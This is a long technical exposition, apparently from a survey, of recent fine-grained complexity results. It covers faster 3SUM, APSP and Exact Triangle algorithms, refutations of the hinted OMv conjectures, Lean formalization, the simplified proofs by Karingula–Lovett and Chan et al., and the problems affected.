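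The same footnote improves the 3SUM bound to n^1.9965 using the randomized shortcut by Kopelowitz, Pettie and Porat. Majdoddin estimates that the proof of the deterministic version keeps only about a twenty-fifth of the saving.

Majdoddin also found deterministic reductions that keep the whole saving, up to factors smaller than any power of n. The original reduction loses half of the saving because it checks all false positives of a single prime by scanning. The new ones filter the candidates in O(log n) stages. Each stage uses a product of several primes, chosen one at a time to leave as few false positives as possible. The matrix algorithm itself counts the false positives, since it finds the exact number of common neighbours.

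These reductions can be combined with the five-multiplication identity from the previous section, which improves the matrix algorithm itself:

| Version | 3SUM | Exact Triangle | APSP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alman and Vassilevska Williams | n^1.9992 | n^2.9983 | n^2.99942 |
| New identity only | n^1.99863 | n^2.9973 | n^2.99909 |
| New reductions only | n^1.9965 | n^2.9965 | n^2.9965 |
| Both | n^1.9945 | n^2.9945 | n^2.9945 |

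The saving in the exponent for 3SUM is now about 0.0055, seven times the original 0.0008. But the reductions add large powers of log n to the running time. With the original matrix algorithm, they speed up 3SUM only once n has about 200,000 digits. The new identity doesn't add these powers, so it gives the better bound for smaller n, although it too helps only when n is far beyond any practical size.

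### Arbitrary real numbers

Real numbers don't have remainders modulo a prime, so the method with labels does not work for them. For this case, the write-up uses a reduction that Chan, Vassilevska Williams and Xu published in 2022. It relies on a rearrangement known as Fredman's trick:

a′ + b′ < a + b exactly when a′ − a < b − b′.

In a min-plus product, a and a′ come from the same row of A, and b and b′ from the same column of B. Each side of the comparison on the left depends on both the row and the column, but each side of the one on the right depends on only one of them. An algorithm can therefore compute the differences for each row and each column separately, sort them all together, and use their order to determine the result of each comparison.

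The algorithm cuts A into blocks of d = n^(1/40) columns and B into matching blocks of rows. Within a block, it finds the smallest of d sums for each pair (i, j) by a random search that repeatedly narrows the range of possible sums. At each step, it has to count how many of the d sums are smaller than the current candidate.

Fredman's trick turns this into counting how often a number from row i comes before the corresponding number from column j in a sorted list. A method that Jiří Matoušek introduced in 1991 cuts the list into sections, compares numbers in the same section directly, and counts those in different sections with a thin matrix product. The numbers in the list depend on the current candidate, so each candidate k has its own product. From that product we need only the entries for pairs (i, j) whose candidate is k, which on average is one pair in d.

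Counting directly takes d = n^0.025 steps per pair, while the matrix algorithm takes about n^0.0229. This 0.0021 difference in exponent gives the Las Vegas algorithms an expected time of O(n^2.998) for APSP and Exact Triangle. A similar argument gives O(n^1.998) for 3SUM. These algorithms also work on integers, where their exponents are lower than those of the paper's deterministic algorithms.

Kerr's lower bound does not apply here because it covers only algorithms that add numbers and take minima. Fredman's trick also subtracts, and after sorting, the algorithm multiplies matrices of counts rather than the original weights. A similar lower bound of n² for 3SUM does not apply either, because it covers only algorithms that examine three input numbers in each comparison, and Fredman's trick compares four.

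The random search was the only randomized part of the real-number algorithms. In November, Chan and colleagues replaced it with new deterministic reductions. *Real-to-Integer Reduction for All-Pairs Shortest Paths* (2026) and *Faster Deterministic All-Pairs Shortest Paths with Real Edge Weights* (2026) have since continued the work on real weights.

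## Answering queries that are not known in advance

Alman and Vassilevska Williams added a data structure to the model's algorithm. It is for applications in which requests arrive one at a time and may depend on earlier answers.

### Offline and online Set Disjointness

In offline Set Disjointness, the algorithm receives the sets together with the pairs to compare. In the *online* version, it first preprocesses two families of N sets, all drawn from the same D elements. It must then answer whether any given set from the first family intersects any given set from the second. Each query corresponds to one entry of the matrix product XY.

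The online version may be harder. The pruned recursion works only if the wanted entries are given in advance, but before the first query arrives, any of the N² entries could be wanted. The preparation also has to take less time than writing down N² answers, so it must store fewer than N² numbers, and each one has to be useful for many entries.

Before the new result, there were essentially two ways to solve the problem. Alman and Vassilevska Williams improve on both when N is at least D^18:

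| Method | Preparation | One query | One query when D = 1,000,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compute all answers in advance | N^(2+o(1)) | Constant | 1 |
| Store the sets and compare them on request | N·D | D | 1,000,000 |
| New data structure | N²/D^0.063 | D^0.437 | About 420 |

The data structure is deterministic and also works for matrices with integer entries of polynomial size. Its query time is below √D, which matters because the reductions from 3SUM and APSP produce about N²/√D wanted pairs per instance. At √D steps per query, the queries alone would take about N² steps.

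### Dividing the leaves between preparation and query

The data structure keeps the tiles and encodings of the simpler algorithm, and again sorts an entry's leaves by order. A leaf's order is the number of the entry's inner levels at which the leaf uses a Pᵢⱼ instead of P₀.

Before any query arrives, the algorithm adds up the products at the widely shared high-order leaves in groups, which the paper calls *boxes*. It multiplies out the few low-order leaves when it receives a query.

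In the earlier example with L = 6 and m = 2, an entry with inner levels 2 and 5 has 100 leaves. Suppose that a query multiplies out only the private leaf, which has P₀ at both inner levels. The other 99 leaves then fall into 18 boxes:

| Choice at level 2 | Choice at level 5 | Number of boxes | Leaves in each box |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any of the ten | One particular Pᵢⱼ | 9 | 10 |
| One particular Pᵢⱼ | P₀ | 9 | 1 |

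A query for this entry adds up one product and 18 stored sums instead of 100 products.

Other entries can use the same boxes. For example, one box allows any choice at level 2, has P₃₁ at level 5, and has a particular Pᵢⱼ at each of the other four levels. Nothing in it marks level 5 as an inner level, so entries with inner levels 2 and 3, 2 and 4, or 2 and 6 can also use it if their outer positions match. This box therefore serves four entries.

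In general, a query multiplies out the leaves of order below some number t, and the boxes cover the rest. To find a leaf's box, one goes through the entry's inner levels from last to first and stops after finding t levels with a Pᵢⱼ. The box fixes the leaf's choices at the levels examined and allows all ten choices at the earlier inner levels. Every leaf of order t or higher belongs to exactly one of the entry's boxes. For m = 4 and t = 2, for instance, 486 boxes cover 9,963 of the entry's 10,000 leaves, and the query multiplies out the other 37.

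The free levels must allow P₀ as well as the nine other choices. Otherwise, each box would contain only leaves with P₀ at the same levels, and an entry would need separate boxes for nearly every subset of its m inner levels. There are 2^m = √D subsets, so a query would take about √D steps and the saving would disappear.

The preparation has two steps:

1. It encodes every band of X and every band of Y, as before.
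2. For every tile, it computes the values of all boxes, from the smallest to the largest. A box without free levels is a single leaf, so its value is one product. Any other box splits into ten smaller ones, one for each choice at its last free level, and its value is the sum of theirs.

A query then has three:

1. It finds the tile that contains the requested entry, and the entry's label.
2. It multiplies the two encoded numbers at each of the entry's leaves of order below t.
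3. It looks up the entry's boxes and adds their values. There are (m choose t)·9^t of them, as many as the entry has leaves of order exactly t.

### Setting the trade-off

A larger t slows queries but reduces the number of boxes to compute. The number of boxes in a tile is at most m + 1 times the number of its leaves of order t or higher. The number of leaves falls with each higher order, and it falls faster in a longer recursion.

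The theorem uses t = m/9, rounded up, and L = 21m. With these values, each order has less than 9/20 as many leaves as the one before. Ignoring logarithmic factors, there are at most (9/20)^(m/9) boxes per entry of the product, which is about 1/D^0.064, and a query takes about D^0.428 steps. The theorem states slightly weaker exponents, 0.063 and 0.437, to account for the logarithmic factors.

In the simpler algorithm, with L = 19m, this ratio was 1/2, so it saves less. The encodings in the longer recursion take more computation, but the recursion still fits the condition N ≥ D^18 because the new proof uses a more careful count of that computation. The count includes the fact that one encoding covers a whole band of blocks, which the simpler proof did not need.

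For m = 90, there are at most 5.6 per cent as many boxes as entries. A query adds up about 2 × 10^22 numbers, while √D is about 1.2 × 10^27. N would need more than 970 digits, so this data structure is no more practical than the algorithm it extends.

Other choices of L and t give other trade-offs. In the following table, the last three columns contain the exponent γ for which the preparation takes about N²/D^γ steps:

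| Length of the recursion | Largest D | Query time D^0.10 | Query time D^0.43 | Query time D^0.90 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40m | N^0.029 | 0.0205 | 0.1175 | 0.3095 |
| 21m | N^0.056 | 0.0112 | 0.0640 | 0.1685 |
| 12m | N^0.099 | 0.0028 | 0.0160 | 0.0423 |
| 10.5m | N^0.114 | 0.0007 | 0.0043 | 0.0114 |

As the length approaches 10m, the limit on D approaches N^0.1204 and the saving shrinks towards nothing. Below that limit, the query time can be any fixed power of D, however small, and the preparation still saves some power of D.

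The data structure also gives back the offline theorem. Preparing the matrices and then asking about the |W| wanted positions in turn takes

O(N²/D^0.063 + |W|·D^0.437)

steps. When |W| is N²/√D, the second term is also N²/D^0.063, because 0.5 − 0.437 = 0.063. Karingula and Lovett obtain a larger saving for the offline problem, about D^(1/8), when N is at least a sufficiently high fixed power of D. But their algorithm takes the list of pairs as part of its input.

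### The Online Matrix–Vector problem and its hinted versions

The conjectures that the data structure refutes concern *dynamic* problems, in which the input keeps changing and an algorithm must update its answers without starting over. One such problem is keeping the inverse of an n×n matrix up to date while single entries or whole columns change. Many of the best algorithms for changing graphs rely on maintaining such an inverse, for example to track the size of a largest matching or whether one vertex can reach another.

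Much of the evidence that such problems are hard comes from the Online Matrix–Vector problem, or OMv. An algorithm receives an n×n matrix of zeros and ones and then n vectors, one at a time, and must multiply the matrix by each vector before receiving the next. The products are Boolean, so an entry is 1 if the ordinary product would be positive and 0 otherwise. According to the OMv conjecture, this takes n^(3−o(1)) time in total.

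For maintaining a matrix inverse as single entries change, this conjecture can give a lower bound of only about n steps per operation. The n vectors contain up to n² bits, and each single-entry update inserts only a few of them, so inserting all the vectors takes about n² updates. Dividing n³ steps among n² updates gives n steps per update. The best algorithm, from *Dynamic Matrix Inverse* (van den Brand, Nanongkai and Saranurak, 2019), took n^1.407 steps per operation.

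To explain this gap, they proposed three problems in which most of the information arrives early, as a *hint*, and a short message later selects the part that matters. The sizes t, t₁ and t₂ are fixed powers of n, smaller than n itself:

- **v-hinted Mv.** An n×t matrix M arrives first, then a t×n matrix V, and finally a number i. The algorithm has to output M times column i of V.
- **Mv-hinted Mv.** A large n×n matrix and a t×n matrix V arrive first. A list of t column numbers then selects the columns of the large matrix that form M. Finally, a number j arrives, and the output is M times column j of V.
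- **uMv-hinted uMv.** An n×t₁ matrix U, a large n×n matrix and a t₂×n matrix V arrive first. Two messages then select t₁ rows and t₂ columns of the large matrix, which form M. Finally, two numbers i and j arrive, and the output is the single number obtained from row i of U, M and column j of V.

In the first problem, an algorithm can compute all of MV as soon as V arrives, or it can wait for i and compute one matrix–vector product in n·t steps. Van den Brand and colleagues conjectured that no algorithm beats both options at once by a power of n, even with any polynomial amount of time to process M beforehand. They also made two analogous conjectures. They were cautious about all three, writing that whether to believe them "might depend on the readers' opinions", and presented them mainly as a simple common explanation for why progress on many problems seemed to have stalled.

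The idea of a hint goes back to Pătrașcu's multiphase problem of 2010, in which a matrix, a vector and a row number arrive in turn and the output is one inner product. Pătrașcu showed that this problem is hard if the 3SUM hypothesis is true, and used that result to derive lower bounds for dynamic graph problems. *Unconditional Boolean Dynamic Lower Bounds from Disjointness* (2026) points out that the hypothesis no longer supports those lower bounds.

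### A third option for thin hints

Write t as n^τ. When τ is small, MV is a thin product. Computing all of it takes at least n² steps, and waiting takes n^(1+τ) steps. For τ below 1/18, the data structure beats both:

1. When V arrives, it prepares M and V, with N = n and D = n^τ. This takes O(n^(2−0.063τ)) steps.
2. When i arrives, it answers one query for each of the n entries in column i of MV. This takes n·D^0.437 steps, or O(n^(1+0.437τ)).

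For τ = 0.05, the exponents are about 1.997 and 1.022, compared with the conjectured 2 and 1.05. The queries return exact counts, which also determine the Boolean entries. The offline algorithm could not replace the data structure, because i arrives only after the preparation time has ended.

With the other settings from the trade-off, the argument works for every τ below 0.1204, with smaller savings. It does not depend on the exponent of matrix multiplication or use the extra time that the conjecture allows before V arrives.

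The second conjecture fails in the same range for the same reason, since M and V are both known once the column numbers arrive. For the third, Alman and Vassilevska Williams cut U into blocks of t₂ rows and prepare the product of each block with M. The final answer is then a sum of at most t₂ entries, each requiring one query. If t₁ = n^τ₁ and t₂ = n^τ₂, this works when τ₁ is below 0.1204·τ₂.

Majdoddin uses the five-multiplication identity to extend the first two refutations to values of τ below about 0.172. He also refutes the third conjecture for more combinations of sizes by doing some of the work in a phase that the original proof does not use.

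The plain OMv conjecture is unaffected. Its vectors arrive without a hint, so there is no second matrix to prepare.

### The lower bounds that depended on the hints

Van den Brand and colleagues derived lower bounds from their conjectures by using a dynamic algorithm to solve the hinted problems. For the first conjecture, the algorithm maintains the product MV, starting with V = 0. When the hint arrives, t row updates fill in V, and when i arrives, a single query returns column i of MV.

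If each update took fewer than n^(2−τ) steps by a factor of some power of n, the n^τ updates together would take fewer than n² steps. For thin hints, the conjecture therefore implied that either an update takes about n^(2−τ) steps or a column query takes about n^(1+τ). A further reduction extends this to the matrix inverse.

The main lower bounds come from hints that are much less thin, and they keep their support:

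- **Column updates and row queries.** The bound of n^1.528 for the matrix inverse balances update time and query time at τ ≈ 0.53. The range of thin products that Amanov and colleagues reached in 2026 moves this balance to τ = 0.5 and lowers the bound to n^1.5, still far outside the refuted range.
- **Updates and queries of single entries.** The bound of n^1.407, which also covers determinants, ranks and perfect matchings in bipartite graphs, uses the third conjecture with τ₁ + τ₂ ≈ 1.41. Since τ₂ is below 1, τ₁ is above 0.4, while the refutation needs it to be below 0.1204·τ₂.

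The bounds that lose their support are for algorithms with very fast queries and slow updates. In 2004, Piotr Sankowski gave an algorithm for maintaining a matrix inverse that updates an entry of the matrix in O(n^(2−τ)) steps and returns an entry of the inverse in O(n^τ). The second conjecture implied that this is essentially optimal. For τ below 0.1204, there is no longer a reason to think so, but nobody has a faster algorithm. The new data structure does not provide one, because the reductions turn fast algorithms for the dynamic problems into fast algorithms for the hinted ones, not the reverse.

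A 2024 result by Haeupler, Long and Saranurak on *distance oracles*, data structures that return approximate distances in a graph, is also affected. It concerns graphs whose edges are only added or only removed. Relying on the second conjecture, they showed that for approximation factors below 5/3, no oracle can combine nearly instant queries with updates faster than n² by any power of n. The surviving cases of the conjecture still rule out updates in O(n^1.87) time, but not updates between that and n². Majdoddin's extension lowers the 1.87 to about 1.82.

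The third affected result concerns *attention*, the operation in language models that weighs each piece of a text against the others. In 2024, van den Brand, Song and Zhou gave a data structure that updates the output of attention when a single input number changes. They proved it optimal for every τ between 0 and 1, assuming a variant of the second conjecture. The refutation also applies to that variant, so the proof of optimality needs a new assumption for τ below 0.1204.

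## How the result was checked and proved again

Alman and Vassilevska Williams vouch for everything in their paper, including the parts that Claude discovered or helped to write. But people can miss mistakes in a long proof, even one they have rewritten themselves. A proof checker such as Lean finds these mistakes, though only in theorems that someone has translated into its formal language. A second proof by a different method adds further support because it would hold even if the first were wrong. 3SUM now has both a formal proof and a second proof by a different method. APSP has a formal proof and several simplified ones, but the simplified proofs still rely on the write-up's central idea.

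### The Lean formalization

The formalization that Anthropic's internal model wrote for the finished paper uses Lean 4 and Mathlib, a large library of mathematics already written in Lean. According to Alman and Vassilevska Williams, it covers these theorems for integer inputs:

- Exact Triangle in O(n^2.9983) time
- 3SUM in O(n^1.9992) time
- the min-plus product and APSP in O(n^2.99942) time
- Zero-Weight k-Clique in O(n^(k − 0.0017·⌊k/3⌋)) time for every k from 3 upwards, where ⌊k/3⌋ is k/3 rounded down

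It also covers all the lemmas and earlier results that these theorems rely on. The argument combines one new algorithm with decades of older work, so a mistake in an old reduction from 3SUM or APSP to Exact Triangle would have been just as damaging as one in the new algorithm. A formalization that assumed the old results were correct would not have found such a mistake.

The list leaves out the algorithms for real numbers, the refutation of the three hinted conjectures, and the minimum-weight and maximum-weight versions of k-Clique. Readers have to rely on the authors' word and the printed proofs for these results.

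The data structure is not on the list either, but the formalization must include part of its proof in some form, because the exponent 2.9983 for Exact Triangle depends on the data structure's larger saving. The formal proof needs an equally strong bound only for wanted entries given in advance, not for queries that arrive one at a time.

### What a reader still has to check

People usually skip obvious steps when they write a proof. Lean requires every step, however trivial, according to Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem*. Once Lean has accepted a complete proof, readers no longer have to follow the steps, but they still have to check that the formal statement means the same as the printed theorem.

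A formal statement is harder to write for a running time than for a claim about whole numbers, because someone has to define a machine, the steps it can take, and what it means for a program to solve the problem. Lean's *Integer multiplication in time O(n log n)* formally states a 2021 theorem by David Harvey and Joris van der Hoeven. The original theorem is about Turing machines with several tapes, while the formal statement uses Mathlib's machines with several stacks. According to a note, two stacks can simulate one tape.

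The 3SUM theorem is about the word RAM, so its formal version needs a suitable definition of that machine. A machine with tapes or stacks cannot jump directly to a distant memory cell, and the extra moves could easily use up a saving of n^0.0008. In ordinary language, the statement should amount to this:

> For every constant c, there are a program P and a constant C such that, for every n ≥ 2 and every list of n integers between −n^c and n^c, P stops within C·n^1.9992 steps and answers yes exactly when three of the numbers sum to zero.

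Small changes to this statement would make it easy to prove but worthless. For example, it could allow a different program for each n. There are only finitely many possible lists for any fixed n, so the program could contain the answers to all of them and find the right one by branching on the input, in little more than n steps.

If a machine could multiply integers of any length in one step, a program could solve 3SUM quickly by turning the list into one huge integer, with a 1 at position a for every number a in the list. Multiplying such integers adds the positions, so a few multiplications would show whether three numbers have the required sum. Building the integers takes only about n log n steps. A reader therefore has to check that the machine's words have O(log n) bits, and also that one program works for all n.

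Lean also allows the word "sorry" as a placeholder for a missing proof, and authors can add their own axioms. A Lean command lists every axiom a theorem depends on, and a missing proof shows up in that list, so readers don't have to search for either by eye. Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem in Lean* describes a proof that passes this check, with only Lean's three standard axioms and no placeholders.

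A formal theorem can differ from the announced one. Novaknown's *Anthropic's AI-written ETH Proof Was Checked by Copies of the Same AI* (2026) reports that OpenAI's Lean proof on the exponential-time hypothesis covers a weaker theorem than the company announced. In Anthropic's paper on the same hypothesis, AI models compared the Lean proof with the printed one. Lean cannot make that comparison because it does not interpret the printed text.

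A formal proof can also leave readers without an explanation. According to Chan and colleagues, by 21 October a website that tracks 3SUM algorithms listed one, verified in Lean, that runs in about n^1.921 time. It is much faster than the write-up's algorithm, but nobody had written a paper explaining how it works.

### A multiplication rule with shared products

Sankeerth Rao Karingula of the company Agentin AI and Shachar Lovett of the University of California, San Diego, had a simplified proof of the 3SUM and APSP results by 14 October, nine days after the write-up. Mathematicians have begun to compete to write the shortest explanation of an AI proof. In November, Quanta Magazine's column *Transformation* reported that they kept posting simpler versions of an OpenAI proof in number theory, one of them only three pages long.

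Karingula and Lovett solve the same matrix problem, computing w wanted entries of a thin product. They start from a smaller case of Schönhage's identity, which computes the inner product p₁q₁ + p₂q₂ with seven multiplications. It uses two additional numbers, p₃ = 0 and q₃ = −q₁ − q₂. For each j from 1 to 3, there are two products:

(x₁ + pⱼ)(yⱼ + qⱼ) and (x₂ − pⱼ)yⱼ.

The sum of these six products, minus (x₁ + x₂)(y₁ + y₂ + y₃), is exactly p₁q₁ + p₂q₂. To see why, one can multiply out the two products for a given j, which add up to

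(x₁ + x₂)yⱼ + x₁qⱼ + pⱼqⱼ.

Summed over the three values of j, the first terms equal the seventh product, which the identity subtracts. The second terms cancel because the three q's sum to zero, and the third terms give the inner product because p₃ is zero.

For example, let x = (1, 2), y = (1, 1, 2), p₁ = p₂ = 1, q₁ = 2 and q₂ = 3. The six products are 6, 1, 8, 1, −3 and 4, which add up to 17. The seventh is 3·4 = 12, and subtracting it from 17 gives 5, which equals 1·2 + 1·3.

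Using seven multiplications to compute an inner product is wasteful when two are enough. But the x's and y's can be any numbers because they cancel. Karingula and Lovett set them to matrix entries that belong to other outputs, so the same six products can help with several outputs at once.

Their rule has a parameter k. When k = 2, it multiplies a 4×2 matrix by a 2×3 matrix, so the result has 12 entries. The rule uses 36 *shared* products, which one can arrange in a 6×6 grid:

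```
·  ·  ·  C  ·  ·
R  R  R  X  R  R
·  ·  ·  C  ·  ·
·  ·  ·  C  ·  ·
·  ·  ·  C  ·  ·
·  ·  ·  C  ·  ·
```

The grid has six rows and six columns, and each of these 12 lines corresponds to one entry. Each entry is the sum of the six products on its line minus a *private* product that no other entry uses. Here one entry uses the row marked R, another uses the column marked C, and both use the product X.

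In Karingula and Lovett's example, X has the form (b − a)·v, where a and b are entries of the left matrix and v is an entry of the right one. For the column, b·v is one of the two terms of the desired inner product. For the row, −a·v cancels an unwanted term from another product.

With k = 2, the sharing is far too weak. Computing all 12 entries takes 36 shared and 12 private products, or 48 multiplications, while the direct method takes only 24. For larger k, the grid has k dimensions and 6^k shared products. Each product lies on k lines, one in each direction, so it serves k entries. There are k·6^(k−1) lines in total, which gives 6/k shared products per entry:

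| k | Size of the result | Shared products per entry | All products per entry |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4 × 3 | 3 | 4 |
| 6 | 192 × 243 | 1 | 2 |
| 81 | About 10^26 × 10^38 | 0.074 | 1.074 |

The direct method takes two multiplications per entry, so the rule needs fewer only when k is above 6. Even then, computing every entry takes more than one multiplication per entry, because each entry has its own private product in addition to the shared ones. When only a few entries are needed, the algorithm can skip the private products of the others, and for large k there are few shared products.

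### Counting requests instead of leaves

The rule also works on blocks of larger matrices, where each step halves the inner dimension d. After t = log₂ d steps, the inner dimension is 1 and each remaining entry takes one multiplication. Each step also replaces a request for one entry with one request in a private subproblem and six in shared ones. If two requests are for the same entry of the same subproblem, the algorithm keeps only one.

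Suppose the full result is an n×m matrix, and consider the requests that go through s shared steps and t − s private steps in some fixed order. The w original requests produce at most 6^s·w of them. But each shared step multiplies the number of available positions by 6/k, so there are only 6^s·nm/k^s positions for these requests. Their number is therefore at most

6^s·min{w, nm/k^s}.

The steps can occur in (t choose s) orders, so the total is at most the sum of (t choose s)·6^s·min{w, nm/k^s} over s from 0 to t.

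When k = 2, the number of positions triples at every shared step, so the second limit is no help. It shrinks only when k is above 6. For d = 2^20, or about a million, one wanted entry in √d = 1,024, and k = 5,184, the limits are as follows:

| Shared steps | Limit from requests, as a multiple of nm | Limit from positions, as a multiple of nm |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.00098 | 1 |
| 1 | 0.117 | 0.023 |
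| 2 | 6.7 | 0.00025 |
| 3 | 240 | 0.000002 |

Taking the smaller limit in each row gives a total of about 0.024 multiplications per entry of the full product, whereas separate inner products would take 1,024 per entry.

The write-up compares similar limits, but switches from one to the other at a fixed point. Karingula and Lovett instead use the fact that the smaller of two numbers is at most the square root of their product. The binomial theorem then turns the whole sum into one expression:

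√(w·nm)·(1 + 6/√k)^t.

If one in every √d entries is wanted, √(w·nm) is nm/d^(1/4). The algorithm then saves anything only if the remaining factor is below d^(1/4), which by this formula requires k above about 1,000. With k = 5,184, the factor is (13/12)^t, or about d^0.116, and the algorithm saves a factor of more than d^(1/8).

### What the shorter proof gains and gives up

The new rule computes each entry exactly, so the proof doesn't need the carefully placed zeros that remove errors in the write-up. It also works on a single matrix product throughout, whereas the write-up has to pack many independent products into one recursion and arrange them in tiles. Chan and colleagues count about 18 pages explaining the matrix algorithm in the write-up and seven in Karingula and Lovett's paper. The reductions from 3SUM and APSP would add at least two pages.

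The disadvantage is that the matrices must be far thinner. The algorithm first prepares combinations of the input entries, and the bound on this work requires n to be at least d^(6k). For k = 5,184, that is d^31,104, compared with D^18 in the write-up. In the example with d = 2^20, n would have to be a number about 187,000 digits long.

Karingula and Lovett did not try to optimize the constants and do not state final exponents. With the parameters in their proof, the saving for APSP is less than n^0.0000007, compared with n^0.00058 in the write-up. The smaller saving is still a fixed power of n, so it refutes the APSP hypothesis.

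Their paper credits Alman and Vassilevska Williams with the central idea of exploiting a sparse set of wanted entries. It also uses the write-up's deterministic reduction from Exact Triangle to the lopsided triangle problem, so a mistake in that reduction would affect both proofs for APSP. The paper's 3SUM proof does not depend on the reduction because it avoids Exact Triangle.

Agentin AI coordinated many AI agents that explored other proof strategies and possible simplifications. The two authors directed the work and evaluated the agents' arguments. They used OpenAI's ChatGPT and its coding tool Codex to refine the proof, check calculations, and simplify the analysis of the recursion, among other things. Like Alman and Vassilevska Williams, they take responsibility for the final text.

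### A proof for 3SUM without matrix multiplication

The November paper by Chan and colleagues comes closer to an independent proof, but only for 3SUM. Its main part solves the problem in about five pages, without multiplying matrices. It uses the three-list version of 3SUM, where the task is to find numbers a, b and c, one from each list, such that a + b = c.

The method relies on the fact that adding two binary numbers with no 1 in the same position produces no carries, so the sum has a 1 wherever either number does. For example, 5 (0101) plus 10 (1010) is 15 (1111). Treating each number as the set of positions where it has a 1 turns this kind of addition into a union of disjoint sets.

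Most pairs of numbers have a 1 in the same binary position, so the algorithm scrambles the numbers repeatedly. It picks a random prime p and random numbers r, u and v, and replaces a with ar + u, b with br + v, and c with cr + u + v, all modulo p. If a + b = c, the scrambled numbers still satisfy this equation modulo p. They have about 1.2L bits, where L is log₂ n. The algorithm keeps only the a's and b's with exactly 0.2L ones and the c's with exactly 0.4L ones. The a and b of a real solution rarely end up with the right number of ones and no 1 in the same position, so the algorithm needs about n^0.898 attempts to find a solution with good probability.

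In each attempt, the algorithm has to count, for every remaining c, the pairs of sets whose union is c's set. It does this by inclusion–exclusion. For a set S, let F(S) be the number of a's whose sets lie inside S, and G(S) the same number for the b's. If c's set is {1, 2}, the number of pairs is

F({1, 2})·G({1, 2}) − F({1})·G({1}) − F({2})·G({2}) + F(∅)·G(∅).

The first product counts all pairs of sets inside {1, 2}, and the other terms remove the pairs that do not cover both elements. A pair whose union is {1, 2} must be disjoint because of the sizes of the sets.

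Doing this for all possible sets of size 0.4L takes about n^1.102 steps per attempt, or n² steps in total, which is no improvement. But only some of those sets are relevant to the c's. A small set lies inside the sets of many c's, so the algorithm processes all sets of up to 0.367L elements in advance. For each remaining c, it then processes only the larger subsets of that c's set. This reduces the preparation to about n^1.066 steps per attempt, and the whole algorithm takes O(n^1.965) time.

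A pair can also match c modulo p without being a real solution. To detect this, the algorithm adds up (a + b − c)² over all pairs that match a given c. If there is at least one match and the total is zero, every match is real, so every yes is correct. If a false match hides a real one, a later attempt will probably separate them, but the algorithm still has a small chance of missing a solution.

This proof does not use Schönhage's identity or the triangle problem, so a mistake in either would not affect it. It handles only the wanted sets by using trimmed Möbius inversion, which the write-up cites. Chan and colleagues acknowledge that they would not have seriously tried this approach without the write-up, so the new proof is not independent in origin. They obtained their results with ChatGPT Sol 6.1, then rewrote the complicated initial proofs from scratch and checked them. One of the Lean-verified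 algorithms on the 3SUM website also appears to use this kind of convolution.

### Other versions

Other people began publishing expositions about a week after the write-up. One of them, report 2026/247 of the Electronic Colloquium on Computational Complexity, an online archive for the field, also used AI. Majdoddin's paper improves both the matrix algorithm and the reductions, and it has its own Lean formalization. Majdoddin produced the paper and the formalization with publicly available Claude models.

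*Simple, Faster (min, +) Matrix Multiplication and APSP* (Saha and Ye, 2026) gives a newer reduction from APSP to computing chosen entries of a matrix product. Chan and colleagues consider matrix multiplication tools inevitable for APSP, because APSP is equivalent to the min-plus product of two matrices. 3SUM is about sequences of numbers, so they had a reason to look for a method without matrices.

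## Which problems became faster, which lost their evidence of hardness, and which did not change

A fine-grained reduction from A to B turns a fast algorithm for B into a fast algorithm for A. The effect of the new algorithms on any other problem therefore depends on which way its reductions run:

| Known reductions | Effect of the new algorithms | Example |
|---|---|---|
| From the problem to 3SUM, APSP or the triangle problem behind them | A faster algorithm | Tree edit distance |
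| Only from 3SUM or APSP to the problem | No faster algorithm, but less reason to think that none exists | Three points on a line |
| None to 3SUM or APSP, and the problem has a hardness hypothesis of its own | No direct change | Orthogonal Vectors |

### Faster algorithms

Alman and Vassilevska Williams list dozens of problems with new algorithms. Many are equivalent to APSP, such as finding the second shortest route between two vertices of a directed graph, or the block of a matrix with the largest sum. Others only reduce to APSP. Nobody knows a reduction from APSP to computing a graph's diameter (its largest distance), but the diameter becomes faster to compute all the same. The following table ignores factors smaller than any power of n, and δ is a small positive constant that differs from row to row:

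| Problem | Task | Before | Now |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tree edit distance | Turn one labelled tree into another by the cheapest series of deletions, insertions and relabellings | n³ | n^2.9995 |
| Min-plus convolution | Given lists a and b, find for every k the smallest a[i] + b[j] with i + j = k | n² | n^(2−δ) |
| 0/1 Knapsack | Choose the most valuable items that fit within a weight limit t | n + t² | n + t^(2−δ) |
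| Zero-weight k-clique | Find k vertices, all joined to one another, whose edge weights sum to zero | n^k | n^(k − 0.0017·⌊k/3⌋) |
| 3XOR | Find three bit strings, one from each of three lists, whose bitwise XOR is zero | n² | n^(2−δ) |
| Directed unweighted APSP | Find all distances in a graph of one-way edges of length 1 | n^2.5275 | n^(2.5275−δ) |

Biologists use tree edit distance to compare folded RNA molecules. Before the write-up, truly subcubic algorithms for it existed only when every edit operation counted as 1. Min-plus convolution reduces to both 3SUM and the min-plus product, so refuting either the 3SUM or the all-pairs shortest paths hypothesis would have been enough to give it a faster algorithm. A faster knapsack algorithm follows, because the best values for two groups of items, at every weight limit, combine by the same operation with a maximum in place of the minimum. 3XOR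 has no known reduction to 3SUM, but the write-up's method works on it directly.

The result in the last row of the table took the most work. Uri Zwick's 2002 algorithm treats paths of different lengths separately. For shortest paths with about s edges, it chooses roughly n/s vertices so that every such path passes through at least one of them. It then combines the distances to and from these vertices by taking the min-plus product of an n × n/s matrix and an n/s × n matrix, both with entries of at most about s.

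When s is small, the entries are small too, and ordinary fast matrix multiplication can compute the product by writing each distance d as x^d. When s is large, the matrices are so thin that the direct method is fast. The worst case is in between, where the matrices are n^μ wide and both methods take about n^(2+μ) steps. Under the matrix multiplication bounds known at the time of the write-up, μ was 0.5275.

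The new algorithm cuts this worst product into n^(2−2μ) square min-plus products of size n^μ and saves a little time on each. It is the first improvement on Zwick's algorithm that does not come from faster matrix multiplication. Faster matrix multiplication can no longer lower μ, because the thin products of Amanov and colleagues have since brought it down to 1/2, the lowest possible value given that the product has n² entries to write down. With μ at 1/2, Zwick's algorithm takes about n^2.5 steps, and the new algorithm takes fewer.

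### Reductions that no longer count as evidence

One of the oldest 3SUM-hard problems is to decide whether three of n points in the plane lie on a line. The standard reduction places each number a at the point (a, a³). The line through the points for a and b has slope a² + ab + b², and the line through the points for b and c has slope b² + bc + c². For three different numbers, these slopes are equal, and the points lie on a line, exactly when a + b + c = 0. For instance, −9, 3 and 6 become (−9, −729), (3, 27) and (6, 216), and both slopes are 63.

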